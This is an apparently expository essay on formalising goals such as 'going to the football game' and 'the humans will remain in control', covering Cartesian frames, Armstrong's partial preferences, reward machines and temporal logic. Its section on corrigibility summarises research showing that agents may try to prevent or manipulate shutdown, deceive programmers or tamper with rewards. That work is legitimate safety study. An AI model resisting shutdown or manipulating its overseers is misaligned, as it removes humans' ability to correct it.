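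The dispute resumed in June 2025 in the comments on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2*, which asked why Yudkowsky and others expect AIs to be pure consequentialists. One commenter went back to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and found that Yudkowsky usually states or makes obvious what the person in each example cares about. Yudkowsky also discusses someone who values feeling certain while making a decision. He says this isn't mathematically improper, though it would be a strange priority with millions of dollars or human lives at stake.

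The commenter also gave a reason to expect preferences about the future that doesn't need the disputed assumption. An AI with a rule against personally committing murder won't necessarily build a successor with the same rule, but an AI that wants more people to live will want its successor to want that too. Byrnes answered that "I want the world to continuously retain a certain property" is a third kind of goal. It doesn't mention the AI itself, so a successor can inherit it, and it isn't just about the distant future. The commenter agreed that such goals survive the building of successors, which left the two with little disagreement on a point that matters more for "the humans will remain in control" than what Yudkowsky believed in 2018.

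Byrnes remained unconvinced about Yudkowsky. But he added to the post that, if he was misreading Yudkowsky, readers should replace the question with "Why might someone expect pure consequentialism?" He guessed, with low confidence, that Yudkowsky would answer any direct question about utility functions correctly but hadn't worked the answer into the rest of his thinking. It is hard to see what evidence could settle that, but the assumption is false as a claim about the published models.

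### Agents inside the world

The three-step model puts the AI outside the world, connected to it only by actions and observations. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued in *Embedded Agency* (2018) that real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings and are much smaller. An agent that small can't store a list of every possible history. It has to think in coarse concepts like tables and chairs, and somehow connect these to the finer details. An embedded agent therefore needs concepts like the football game more than an agent in the three-step model does.

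A plan is harder to define in this setting because the agent's decision is one of the events in the world. Skade described an agent that imagines which worlds would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure, then picks the output whose worlds it prefers. He wasn't sure anyone had fully formalised this idea.

Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* (2020) are a more finished piece of mathematics. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair. It is simply a table with a row for each element of A and a column for each element of E. The called-off match looks like this:

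| | The match goes ahead | The league calls it off |
|---|---|---|
| She sets out and rides to the stadium regardless | Watches the match | Sits on the stadium steps |
| She sets out and turns back if the match is off | Watches the match | Turns back with an unused ticket |
| She stays in | Misses a match | Misses nothing |

Garrabrant calls a set of worlds *ensurable* if every entry in some row belongs to it. Not watching the match is ensurable because she can stay in, but watching it isn't, because the league can call it off. A set S is *observable* if, for any two rows, there is a row that gives the same result as the first when the world is in S and the same result as the second when it isn't. At breakfast the cancellation isn't observable, because no row leads to "misses nothing" if the match is off and "watches the match" if it is on. Once she has boarded the train, the bottom row is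 gone and the cancellation is observable in the remaining table, which is correct, since she hears the news on the way.

A plan is a row, so we can now recognise the woman on the train as going to the game, which we couldn't do with the match score from the first section. We can count a row as a way of going to the game if it leads to watching the match in every column where there is a match. Only the top two rows qualify. The woman who turned back was following the second row, so she was going to the game, even though there is no game in the world she ended up in.

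We can distinguish the woman delivering food from a spectator by adding a column for the case where the kitchen order is cancelled. But every extra condition adds more columns, and somebody has to decide which ones count. A fan who would have stayed at home in a blizzard was still going to the game. Part of knowing the concept is knowing that kitchen orders are relevant here and blizzards aren't. A Cartesian frame doesn't contain that information, and it has no procedure for learning from examples.

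Garrabrant followed this work in 2021 with *finite factored sets*, which derive an order in time from a structure with no built-in notion of time. A factorisation of a finite set is a collection of ways of dividing it up, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element. Suppose there are four possible Saturdays, and the factors are whether she sets out and whether the league calls off the match. "She attended" also divides up the Saturdays, separating the one where she sets out and the match goes ahead from the other three. Garrabrant counts one variable as earlier than another if the factors it depends on are a proper subset of the other's. Attending depends on both factors and setting out depends only on the first, so setting out comes before attending. Setting out and the cancellation have no factor in common, so neither comes before the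 other.

Causal graphs, the usual tool for such questions, start from variables that the modeller has already chosen. Garrabrant's theory treats every way of dividing up the set as a variable, so a high-level concept like "she attended" is as much a variable as the facts it is made of. So are the other 14 ways of dividing up the set of four Saturdays. The theory can place a concept in time once somebody has picked it out, but it gives no reason to pick "attended" over "set out, or else the match was off".

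### Finding the goal inside a learned world model

So far the modeller has chosen the description of the world. An AI that learns will develop its own and keep revising it, and its goal may no longer mean anything in the new version. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in a 2011 paper for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. (Armstrong later studied a related problem that he named model splintering.)

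De Blanc proposes translating the agent's goal from the old model into the new one. He treats each model as a finite set of states, with a probability that each action leads from one state to another. He then looks for the mapping between the models that makes these probabilities match as closely as possible. A new state usually corresponds to several old states with different probabilities, and its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

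For example, suppose an old model has only two states, "inside the stadium", worth 1, and "outside", worth 0. A new model distinguishes the stands, the stadium kitchen and a headset at home. If the headset maps to "inside" with probability 0.3, the translation gives it a value of 0.3. But if the stands and the kitchen both map to "inside", delivering food to the kitchen is worth 1, the same as sitting in the stands, because the old model has a single state for both. Comparing how the two models behave won't show whether the fan wanted to be in the stands or the kitchen.

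Yudkowsky's *diamond maximiser*, also on Arbital, shows the difficulty more clearly by choosing a goal with a precise definition. A diamond is a lot of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. The task is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Such a program could predict its observations extremely well by searching all possible world models for one that fits them. But the model it finds could describe an unfamiliar physics in which nothing is labelled "carbon". The programmer would need a method for identifying carbon in any model the search might return, and no one has written down such a method.

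"Going to the football game" lacks even the crisp definition, so it looks like the harder target, though it may be easier in one respect. The concept isn't needed in physics, but it is useful to any model that predicts human behaviour well, because it helps predict who will be on the 1:05 train. Byrnes suggested using something like supervised learning, in which people label examples, to connect "the humans will remain in control" to the unlabelled patterns inside a learned world model. He thought the details would be hard to get exactly right, but called it our best bet. A commenter who broadly agreed wanted to force the world model to reason about objects in three-dimensional space. That would help with diamonds or strawberries, but much less with an outing, which isn't an object.

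### Is there a simple core to human control?

Skade wanted Byrnes to look for a simple mathematical core of "the human remains in control". Several people have tried to find one, and some results concern how much the choice of histories can achieve by itself.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) models an agent with preferences over histories and over lotteries between them. At some point the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause it. The second suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to act on these preferences, and that more patient agents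 will make greater sacrifices. Defining preferences over histories instead of end states therefore doesn't prevent agents from trying to control the button.

One of the conditions, though, is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results. Byrnes's proposal deliberately violates that condition, since an AI that cares about "the humans will remain in control" does care whether it has tried. The AI then needs a good concept of manipulation. Soares and colleagues had already considered adding penalties for deception, and thought they would just motivate the AI to search for "exotic ways" to influence the programmers that don't meet the definition of deception. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The objection is strong against a handwritten definition. Whether a learned concept would be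 harder for the AI to get around is an empirical question that Thornley's theorems don't address.

Thornley has since proposed a simpler approach, which is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no preference between being shut down at noon and running until midnight, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. This is Skade's method at its best. Replacing "shutdown" with the length of a history, which anyone can measure, removes much of the problem, though it leaves out the building site, among other things.

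Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, tried to capture control itself. His *CAST* (2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. The most mathematical part, which he titled *Formal (Faux) Corrigibility*, starts from a measure of a person's power. In simplified form,

power = E[v(d) − v(d′)].

Here v and v′ are two randomly drawn sets of values that the person might have. The outcome d is what happens if she acts on v, and d′ is what happens if she acts on v′. Both outcomes are judged by v. She has power to the extent that acting on a set of values leads to better outcomes, judged by those values, than acting on others would.

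Suppose the fan is equally likely to want the game or the garden, and that getting what she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. An assistant that arranges whatever she chooses gives her a power of ½, because v and v′ differ half the time. An assistant that always takes her to the game gives her a power of 0, even if she wants the game. The formula depends on what would have happened if she had wanted something else, which no utility over coarse histories does. Because v comes from a fixed distribution, the assistant gains nothing by talking her into wanting something easier.

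But the difference can also grow because the worse outcome gets worse. Consider an assistant that burns down the stadium whenever she chooses the garden and digs up the garden whenever she chooses the game. If losing what she wanted is worth −10, her power under the formula rises to (1 + 10)/2 = 5½, eleven times what it was with the helpful assistant, though most people would call this assistant a hostage-taker. Harms never proposed building an AI with the formula, and he has since criticised it himself. One could patch it by forbidding the AI to make any outcome worse than it would have been without the AI, but that requires defining a baseline for what would have happened.

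Even a perfect measure of power would apply only to a single moment. To represent "the humans will *remain* in control", we could take the lowest value of power over the century, as with c(t) earlier. Combining moments this way is easier than defining the measure. Control may well have a simple core, because it concerns how outcomes depend on choices, whatever the choices are about. It is much less clear that "going to the football game" has one, so we would learn little about concepts in general from success with CAST.

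*Human Control* (2023) also works with what a person could have done. It defines a variant of corrigibility called *shutdown instructability* and proves that an agent with this property shows appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a negative result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. It considers environments where one action shuts the agent down, with a reward of 0 forever after, and another permanently replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as anything it could normally earn. No single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across such environments, even if it depends on more of the past. The proof relies on the agent counting the replaced rewards as its own. A planner that judges every plan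 by its current concepts, as Byrnes imagined, would have no such reason to tamper with them. The paper's solution is to keep separate scores for deference, access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, with the task ranked last. This ranking settles Skade's question about weighing but makes the agent somewhat less useful, and each score still needs a definition.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) moves back towards ordinary language. It replaces the button with a more general shutdown *request* and limits the problem to specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing requests, since it may be good for an AI to encourage its own shutdown if it is about to cause a catastrophe. One of its requirements is that the AI should not *try to prevent* shutdown requests in those circumstances. This is probably closer to what people want than any rule about a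 button. But it is harder to tell whether someone has made a request than whether a button has been pressed, because a request can be a shout from the next room or an unfinished sentence. It can also be unclear whether an AI is trying to prevent a request, for example when it keeps someone talking about the weather.

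## Stuart Armstrong's partial preferences and webs of connotations

MIRI's models start from a given utility function. Armstrong went on to ask where an AI could get one, and in particular how it could learn what a person wants. The obvious method is to watch what the person does.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

Researchers call this method *inverse reinforcement learning*. A learner observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them, usually assuming that the person acts optimally or makes only random errors. But people's errors are often systematic. If the fan always leaves too late for her train and misses kick-off, the learner may infer that she wants to miss it.

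Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could work out a person's rationality and preferences together. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so includes both her rationality and her biases. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π, meaning it can predict what she would do in every situation, so observing her further can't teach it anything.

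Suppose she goes to every home game. At least four pairs explain this:

| What her planner does | Her reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses whatever earns the most reward | Positive for football |
| Chooses whatever earns the least reward | Negative for football, by the same amount |
| Ignores the reward and follows π | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π chooses, 0 for any other |

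The last row is a step-by-step version of Shah's all-purpose utility function. An AI that believed the second row would try to help her by keeping her away from the stadium. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general, since for any policy and any reward function there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

When several explanations fit, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. In any reasonable programming language, the bottom two rows need only π and a few extra lines, so they are close to the shortest pairs possible. The second row is about as short as the first, because a program that finds the lowest number is about as long as one that finds the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is a good deal longer than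 the silly ones, because it has to include the exact strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate than for wine.

A critic on the online forum LessWrong thought the argument proved too much. A law of nature that lists everything that happens would equally "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists use Occam's razor successfully. The critic added that a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. Armstrong replied that a couple of bits of information would rule out the silly pairs in the table, but that others nearly as bad would replace them.

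The critic seems right that the conjecture is unproven, but the objection doesn't refute the second row. Two minus signs that cancel are harmless in physics because a physicist only needs the prediction. But an AI trying to serve the fan takes R out of the pair and acts on it, so the sign of R matters a great deal.

Using histories instead of states doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setup covers this case if the state contains the whole history. Looking inside the person might help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her action is the same whether she wants the money or wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by losing, but her algorithm is different. In the first case, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance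 is above a half. In the second, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

The two algorithms are easy to tell apart on paper because their variables have names like "board" and "Bob's behaviour", but nothing in Alice's brain has a label. Connecting an internal symbol with what it stands for is an old problem in AI and philosophy, known as *symbol grounding*.

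### Preferences in small mental models

Armstrong defines preferences as something inside people's mental models. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that people's actions and statements can both misrepresent what they want, so he looks at which option they model as better. This definition is an assumption he chose to make, not something he claims to have discovered, and his result with Mindermann shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

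These models are small. Armstrong's example in the interview is a person going to a movie who would prefer to bring someone they like. The model contains the movie, the person, and the friend, who is either present or absent. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the model. He calls such a preference a *partial preference*, and he formalised the idea three times in 2019.

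The original version, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the variables that describe a world into two groups. The *foreground* variables Y are the ones the person is thinking about, and the *background* variables Z are the rest. A partial preference consists of two values of Y, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

(y⁺, z) is better than (y⁻, z) for every z in Z.

Z also contains background facts that a person takes for granted. When Armstrong wonders whether to run or walk home, these include the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 space probe. They are irrelevant only while their values stay within a reasonable range, since he would change his pace if Voyager 2 were about to hit him.

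This fits the called-off match rather well. At breakfast, the fan's foreground is the choice between the game and the garden, and the background is her assumption that the trains are running and the match will take place. When the league calls the match off, the background leaves its normal range and her preference no longer applies, so she has no reason to continue the trip. The formalism doesn't indicate what she will want instead.

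It also has trouble with much simpler preferences. Take "the more people smile, the better the world is". A partial preference compares only two values of Y, so it can't put worlds with one, two and three smiling people in order. Armstrong called this a major flaw, and in July 2019 he switched to a *preorder*. This is a ranking in which every world is at least as good as itself, and in which C is at least as good as A whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A. It can leave some pairs of worlds unranked. If n is the number of people smiling and v is everything else, then

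(n, v) ≤ (m, v) whenever n ≤ m,

and worlds with different v stay unranked. The worlds therefore fall into separate chains, one for each v. Armstrong turned each chain into numbers by spacing its worlds evenly around zero, so that a chain of k + 1 worlds gets −k, −k + 2, and so on up to k.

The numbers then depend on how finely one describes the worlds. Suppose the fan thinks more of the match is better than less. If we count in halves, her chain has three worlds, with values from −2 to 2. If we count in minutes, it has 91 worlds, with values from −90 to 90, which makes the match 45 times as important. A commenter made the same objection with worlds that differ by the position of one atom. Armstrong answered that each partial preference stands for one mental model, in which every step counts equally, and that weak preferences would get a low weight later. The right unit is then the one the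 fan uses in her mental model, which is reasonable but hard to determine.

Preorders also allow circular rankings, such as a belief that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. Armstrong could handle these by treating all the cities on the circle as equal. But he thought preorders were too general and further from how people think than his original version.

In September 2019 he tried again. Let W be the finite set of all possible worlds, which he described as "universes with their whole history". Let X be some of these worlds, and let l be a one-to-one map that sends each world in X to a world in W. The preference is simply

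x > l(x) for every x in X.

Here l makes the one change that the person cares about. For the preference "n + 1 people is better than n people", l removes one person. Applying l repeatedly gives a chain x, l(x), l(l(x)), ..., which stops when nobody is left to remove. Two worlds n steps apart on a chain differ in utility by n. To remove the trouble with halves and minutes, Armstrong then rescales each chain of m worlds so that this difference becomes n/(m − 1) and the top and bottom are always 1 apart.

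### The football game in the final version

Armstrong's worlds are whole histories, so they contain everything needed to represent "going to the football game". Let X be the worlds in which the fan attends, and let l(x) be the same world except that she doesn't attend. Each chain then has two worlds, and attending is worth 1 more than not attending. If l instead removes one minute of attendance, the chain has 91 worlds, and leaving at half-time scores 45/90, or one half, less than watching the whole game. This agrees exactly with the toy score M introduced at the start, so it has the same faults.

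But "the same world except that she doesn't attend" could describe more than one world. She might be on the sofa, in the garden, or inside the stadium carrying crates. She may or may not still have the £40. Her friend may be next to an empty seat or a stranger. Each possibility gives a different l, and the fan may prefer the game to the sofa without preferring it to her sister's wedding.

Armstrong could reply that her own mental model supplies the alternative, just as his did when he was choosing between running and walking. At breakfast her alternative is gardening, so l replaces the match with that. This is a good answer for l(x), but it doesn't specify X, the set of worlds in which she attends the match. The comparison means nothing until somebody decides whether the deliveries, the half-time departures and the headsets belong in X, and making those decisions is the same as having the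 concept of attending.

Even with X settled, the requirement that l be one-to-one is awkward. Suppose the toy world divides the stadium into the stand and the pie kiosk, and the match lasts six moments. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to spend the match inside. If l replaces all of them with the same six moments on the sofa, it maps 64 worlds to one and breaks the requirement. We could drop the requirement and place all 64 worlds one step above the sofa world. But someone still has to decide which details disappear along with the outing, like the visit to the kiosk, and which remain, like the £40.

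### Webs of connotations

Armstrong treats symbol grounding, the question of what such symbols mean, as an empirical matter. In June 2019, between the first two versions of partial preferences, he published a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a utility function. According to the agenda, a variable in someone's head stands for something in the world to the extent that knowing the variable helps to predict that thing. If a pattern in the fan's brain on Friday predicts that she will be in the stands on Saturday, this is evidence that the pattern is about going to the game. Armstrong warns that a researcher who is free to build very complicated internal variables can make one correlate with almost anything.

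A symbol's *web of connotations* is the set of other symbols and concepts that vary together with it in normal human experience. For the football game, the web would include tickets, trains, friends, singing, cold feet and knowing the score. Armstrong's idea is close to the "big bundle of associations" in Byrnes's post, which came out two and a half years later.

Armstrong thinks the choice between closely correlated symbols makes little difference in ordinary life. Suppose that over 1,000 Saturdays the fan watches 200 matches, stays away 795 times and delivers food to the stadium 5 times. "Inside the stadium during the match" and "watching the match" agree on 995 of those days, so an AI could book her tickets for years using either one.

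In unusual settings, though, Armstrong says some concepts "just disintegrate". One of his examples is a preference for "natural" products. People who want these products usually assume they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those qualities still apply where "natural" no longer means much. So an AI could rely on a concept's connotations instead. The headset would then rank high for a woman who goes to see her friends and low for one who goes for the crowd.

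To find out which she is, the AI could ask her. Armstrong would restrict it to *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions that don't put people in an unusual frame of mind. The AI could probably ask "Would you still go if your friends couldn't come?", but it shouldn't give her a long, moving description of life with a headset, because that could create the preference it was supposed to measure. Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, and slightly penalise situations where it is unclear how a person's concepts apply. This is much like Byrnes's suggestion that an AI should rate a plan lower when familiar associations no longer hold.

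Byrnes's remark that his point was foreign to the formalisms he had seen from Armstrong is therefore only partly fair, because Armstrong had the idea but had not formalized it. The agenda describes the web of connotations in ordinary prose, without a formula for how strongly two concepts must vary together or over what range of experience. The map l is precise, but it doesn't include connotations. Armstrong himself said that the vague parts of the agenda still had to become rigorous mathematics and eventually code.

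### Can a machine learn the distinctions?

Armstrong (2020) described an optimistic and a pessimistic answer in *Learning human preferences*. In the optimistic answer, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, which is enough for an algorithm to learn the categories. It can then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels as sources of information about what people want.

In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too tangled in the brain for an algorithm to separate them using a few examples. Given a psychology paper, the algorithm learns only that a human wrote it, which it could have predicted. When people correct its mistakes, it does better on similar cases but goes wrong again on less similar ones. Armstrong stressed that a more intelligent algorithm wouldn't help, because in this scenario the categories are badly defined.

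In a comment on the post, Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from the model. Armstrong replied only that a post on this question was coming.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result may matter little for the football game. The fan has been to the game whether she went because she loves football or because she can't break a bad habit, and a learner can classify most of her Saturdays correctly without knowing which. But the case of the woman delivering food depends on her intention, and a learner that sees only behaviour can always explain what she does with some other combination of goal and planner. The result therefore applies mainly to the part of the concept that concerns intention.

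### Building a utility function

The agenda's final product is a function U_H that represents all of a human H's preferences at roughly one moment. Armstrong would group similar partial preferences, extend each group to compare all possible worlds on the point it concerns, weight the groups and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, and these raise or lower the weights. If the fan wants to go to the game only because she wrongly believes it will cheer her up, U_H should include the wish to be cheerful but not the wish to go.

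The states in U_H can include the history of the world and of the person. Armstrong says that many preferences need this, and gives "don't speak ill of the dead" as an example. He also describes *gratifications*, which are preferences about how somebody achieves something, such as winning a game in a particularly clever way instead of just winning it. The football game fits this category well, because it involves learning the score by watching the match when one could have looked it up at home.

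Armstrong groups gratifications with preferences about what kind of person one is, which he thinks are more fragile than preferences about the world. He suggests combining them with something close to taking the minimum, so that a gain on one can't easily make up for a loss on another. Suppose the fan wants to be a real supporter and a loyal friend, and one plan scores 0.9 and 0.1 on these while another scores 0.45 on both. Adding the scores favours the first plan, by 1.0 to 0.9, but taking the minimum favours the second, by 0.45 to 0.1.

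One reader pointed out that U_H would exist only in the AI's model of the person, because a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description. There would then be no "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising U_H rather than learning it.

### Objections and replies

Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to get from partial preferences to full ones. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on decision theory and AI alignment, doubted this. He said that he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He argued that people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that nobody knows how to teach a machine to do that. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged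 under symbol grounding and the web of connotations, and agreed that machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all". The agenda now claims only that standard machine learning should be able to turn collections of partial preferences into full preferences.

The concession is large because it moves the difficulty into the web of connotations, the least developed part of the agenda. With "going to the football game", one can at least ask the fan about the headset, but there may be nobody who knows whether an alien machine is conscious.

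Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, was sympathetic to the project but thought it had too many parts designed by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features that made sense to them and then lost out to larger models with more computing power. He didn't think that scale alone would solve the problem, though. Human values show up at a level of description above biology and below population statistics, and an AI trained only to predict will move to lower levels if it has the resources. This weakens the hope that any good predictor of people will contain a concept like the football game. A predictor with enough computing power could follow the fan's neurons to the 1:05 train and never need the concept. (Real systems have less computing power than that, and for them the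 shortcut remains useful.)

A commenter answered Steiner that different people's brains also encode the world differently, and yet a traveller can learn what matters to people abroad. The whole field of machine learning is working on how to generalise to new cases. The commenter proposed that a system should find every reasonable way to extend its training examples, make up cases where these disagree, and ask people about them. The headset is one such case. Steiner replied that people who agree on all everyday cases can disagree widely about strange ones, and that their answers to questions about the far future may be inconsistent or badly thought out. This worry is serious for decisions about the far future, but less so for a plan for next Saturday.

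One reader's objection bears most directly on plans. The reader imagined having a detector for corrigibility that takes a decision process as input and returns a score. U_H takes worlds as input, so the reader would have to add one function that infers which decision process was operating in each world, and another that converts the score into utility. The robot also has to predict in the opposite direction, from decision processes to worlds. A robot with superhuman foresight might get all these conversions right, but each one gives a weaker robot another chance to make a mistake.

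Byrnes's match score has the same mismatch, because it applies to plans. When the league calls off the match, an AI with a utility function over worlds has to work out from the fan's train journey there and back what she was planning. The information may well be there, since Armstrong's states include the state of the person, but this is an odd way to recover a plan that she already knew that morning.

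Armstrong still wants a utility function because he expects something like the pizza argument to push agents that can modify their own minds towards consistency, and he would rather start with a stable summary of human preferences than let an unstable one drift. That supports having a consistent ranking, but the ranking could be of plans just as well as of worlds. The reader with the detector thought worlds might have an advantage because they tie the score to something outside the AI. They also accepted that some formal process of synthesis was necessary and that it could end in a utility function.

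Armstrong estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that his approach would lead to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance that some of its ideas would greatly help other methods. He called the agenda a first public draft and kept editing it, mainly to link to newer work, but he doesn't seem to have published a version 1.0. By 2022, when he gave another podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on how an AI should extend its concepts to situations where they no longer clearly apply. For example, an AI might have to decide whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

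## Formal languages for tasks that take time

Engineers who program robots or check software often have to specify a task that takes time, so that a machine can carry it out or confirm that it happened. They have worked on this since the 1970s, mostly without interest in human values. Their notation seems to suit "going to the football game" much better than the work of MIRI or Armstrong did.

### Options

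A reinforcement learning agent normally chooses one small action at a time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, let it also choose *options*, which are whole courses of behaviour such as picking up an object or going to lunch. An option has three parts:

o = (I, π, β).

The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the option can start. The policy π chooses the small actions while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

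For the football game, the initiation set I could contain the states in which it is Saturday morning, the fan has a ticket and the match has not been called off. Following the policy π, she takes the train, finds her seat, watches the match and goes home. The termination probability β is 1 when she gets home. It is also 1 if the league calls off the match, in which case she switches to another option, going home. We might set β to 0.2 at half-time on a cold day, so that one in five such outings ends there.

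Options are useful at breakfast, because the fan can compare the game with the garden without planning every step of either. If an option runs for k steps, brings rewards r₁ to r_k and ends in state s′, it is worth

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k + γᵏV(s′).

Here V(s′) is the value of what she can do from s′ onwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the outcome depends on chance, she averages over the possible outcomes.

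The called-off match is also not a problem, because at one o'clock the option is running, whatever the league announces later. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active option as part of the agent's memory, so someone who could read that memory could tell the spectator from the woman with the crates, who is running a different option. But the memory holds only an index, so the reader would already have to know that option 7 is going to the game and option 12 is delivering food.

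An option specifies how to act, but it is a poor test of whether someone went on an outing, such as a trip to a match. A friend who takes the bus isn't following the option's policy, π, if π specifies another way of getting there. The termination condition, β, only determines when the option stops, so an outing that stops at half-time has ended as properly as one that stops at the front door. None of the option's three parts (the initiation set, π and β) marks an outing as a success.

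### Hierarchical task networks

*Hierarchical task networks* describe an activity by its parts. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022) defines a task network as a set of tasks with a partial order, so some tasks have to come before others while the rest can come in any order. An agent can carry out a *primitive* task directly. To carry out a *compound* task, it needs a *method*, which consists of the task it applies to, a precondition, and a smaller task network that replaces the task. A planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain.

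The football game might look like this:

| Compound task | Methods |
|---|---|
| Go to the game | If there is a match: get a ticket, travel to the stadium, watch the match, travel home, in that order; pack a scarf at any time before leaving |
| Get a ticket | Buy one online, or borrow a season ticket |
| Travel | Take the train if it is running, take the bus, or get a lift |

These six methods cover 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 different outings, even without counting the different times she could pack the scarf. If she learns to cycle, a seventh method raises the number to 32. This is a big improvement on a table of histories, and it allows for plans with gaps. At breakfast the fan has divided "go to the game" into steps but has not yet chosen how to travel, which is an ordinary intermediate stage for such a planner.

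*Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) points out that timeline-based planning aims to carry out an activity, whereas classical planning aims to reach a goal state. Spending the afternoon on the sofa is therefore not a solution to "go to the game", even if the person has a ticket stub at the end of the day. Byrnes wanted much the same distinction for human control.

The methods cover only the variants somebody has listed. Leaving at half-time or wearing the headset counts as a way of going to the game only if somebody has written a method for it. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that writing these networks takes a lot of time, and cites several techniques for learning them from data. "Watch the match" is also a primitive task, at the bottom of the hierarchy, and nothing in the network defines what counts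 as doing it.

### Temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, describes histories with formulas. It starts from *propositions*, statements that are either true or false at each moment, and adds a few operators:

- G p: p is true now and always will be.
- F p: p is true now or will be at some point.
- p U q: q will be true at some point, and p is true until then.

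Let c be the proposition that humans are in control. "The humans will remain in control" is then G c, and "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" is F G c, meaning that from some point on they always are. An AI that takes power tomorrow and hands it back for good in year 99 satisfies the second formula and violates the first. The extra letter F expresses the difference that Byrnes and Skade discussed over many comments, provided that someone can tell when c is true.

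For the football game, we can write

F (kick-off ∧ (watching U whistle)),

where ∧ means "and". At some point the match kicks off, and from then on she watches until the final whistle. The formula is true of the woman who attended and false of the woman who left at half-time. It is also false of the fan on the cancelled trip, and it can't distinguish her afternoon from one on the sofa.

### A reward machine for the football game

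A *reward machine* is better at tracking how far an agent has got through a task. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of states with a start state, some terminal states, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for giving rewards. A separate *labelling function* maps what has just happened in the world to the propositions that are true. The machine changes state based only on those propositions.

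In their example, a robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine stays in its first state until the robot gets coffee, then moves to a second state. Reaching the office in the second state ends the task with a reward of 1, and stepping on a decoration ends it with a reward of 0. The reward for reaching the office therefore depends on the machine's state, which records whether the robot has coffee. The promise to the fan's sister also needed a state that records earlier events. Software can translate many temporal logic formulas into reward machines.

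For the football game, let the propositions be "travelling to the stadium", "watching the match", "called off" and "final whistle". The machine starts in *at home* and moves to *on the way* when she is travelling, then to *in the stands* when she is watching. If she stops watching, it moves to *out of the stands*, and it returns to *in the stands* if she starts watching again. A cancellation ends the run with a score of 0. The final whistle also ends it, with a score of 1 from *in the stands*, ½ from *out of the stands*, and 0 from the other two states.

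| Case | Path before the end | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | At home, on the way, in the stands | 1 |
| Called off on the way | At home, on the way | 0 |
| At the stadium only to deliver food | At home, on the way, and perhaps in the stands | 0, or up to 1 if the labels count her as watching |
| Stayed home | At home | 0 |
| Left at half-time | At home, on the way, in the stands, out of the stands | ½ |
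| Attended through a remote headset | At home | 0 |

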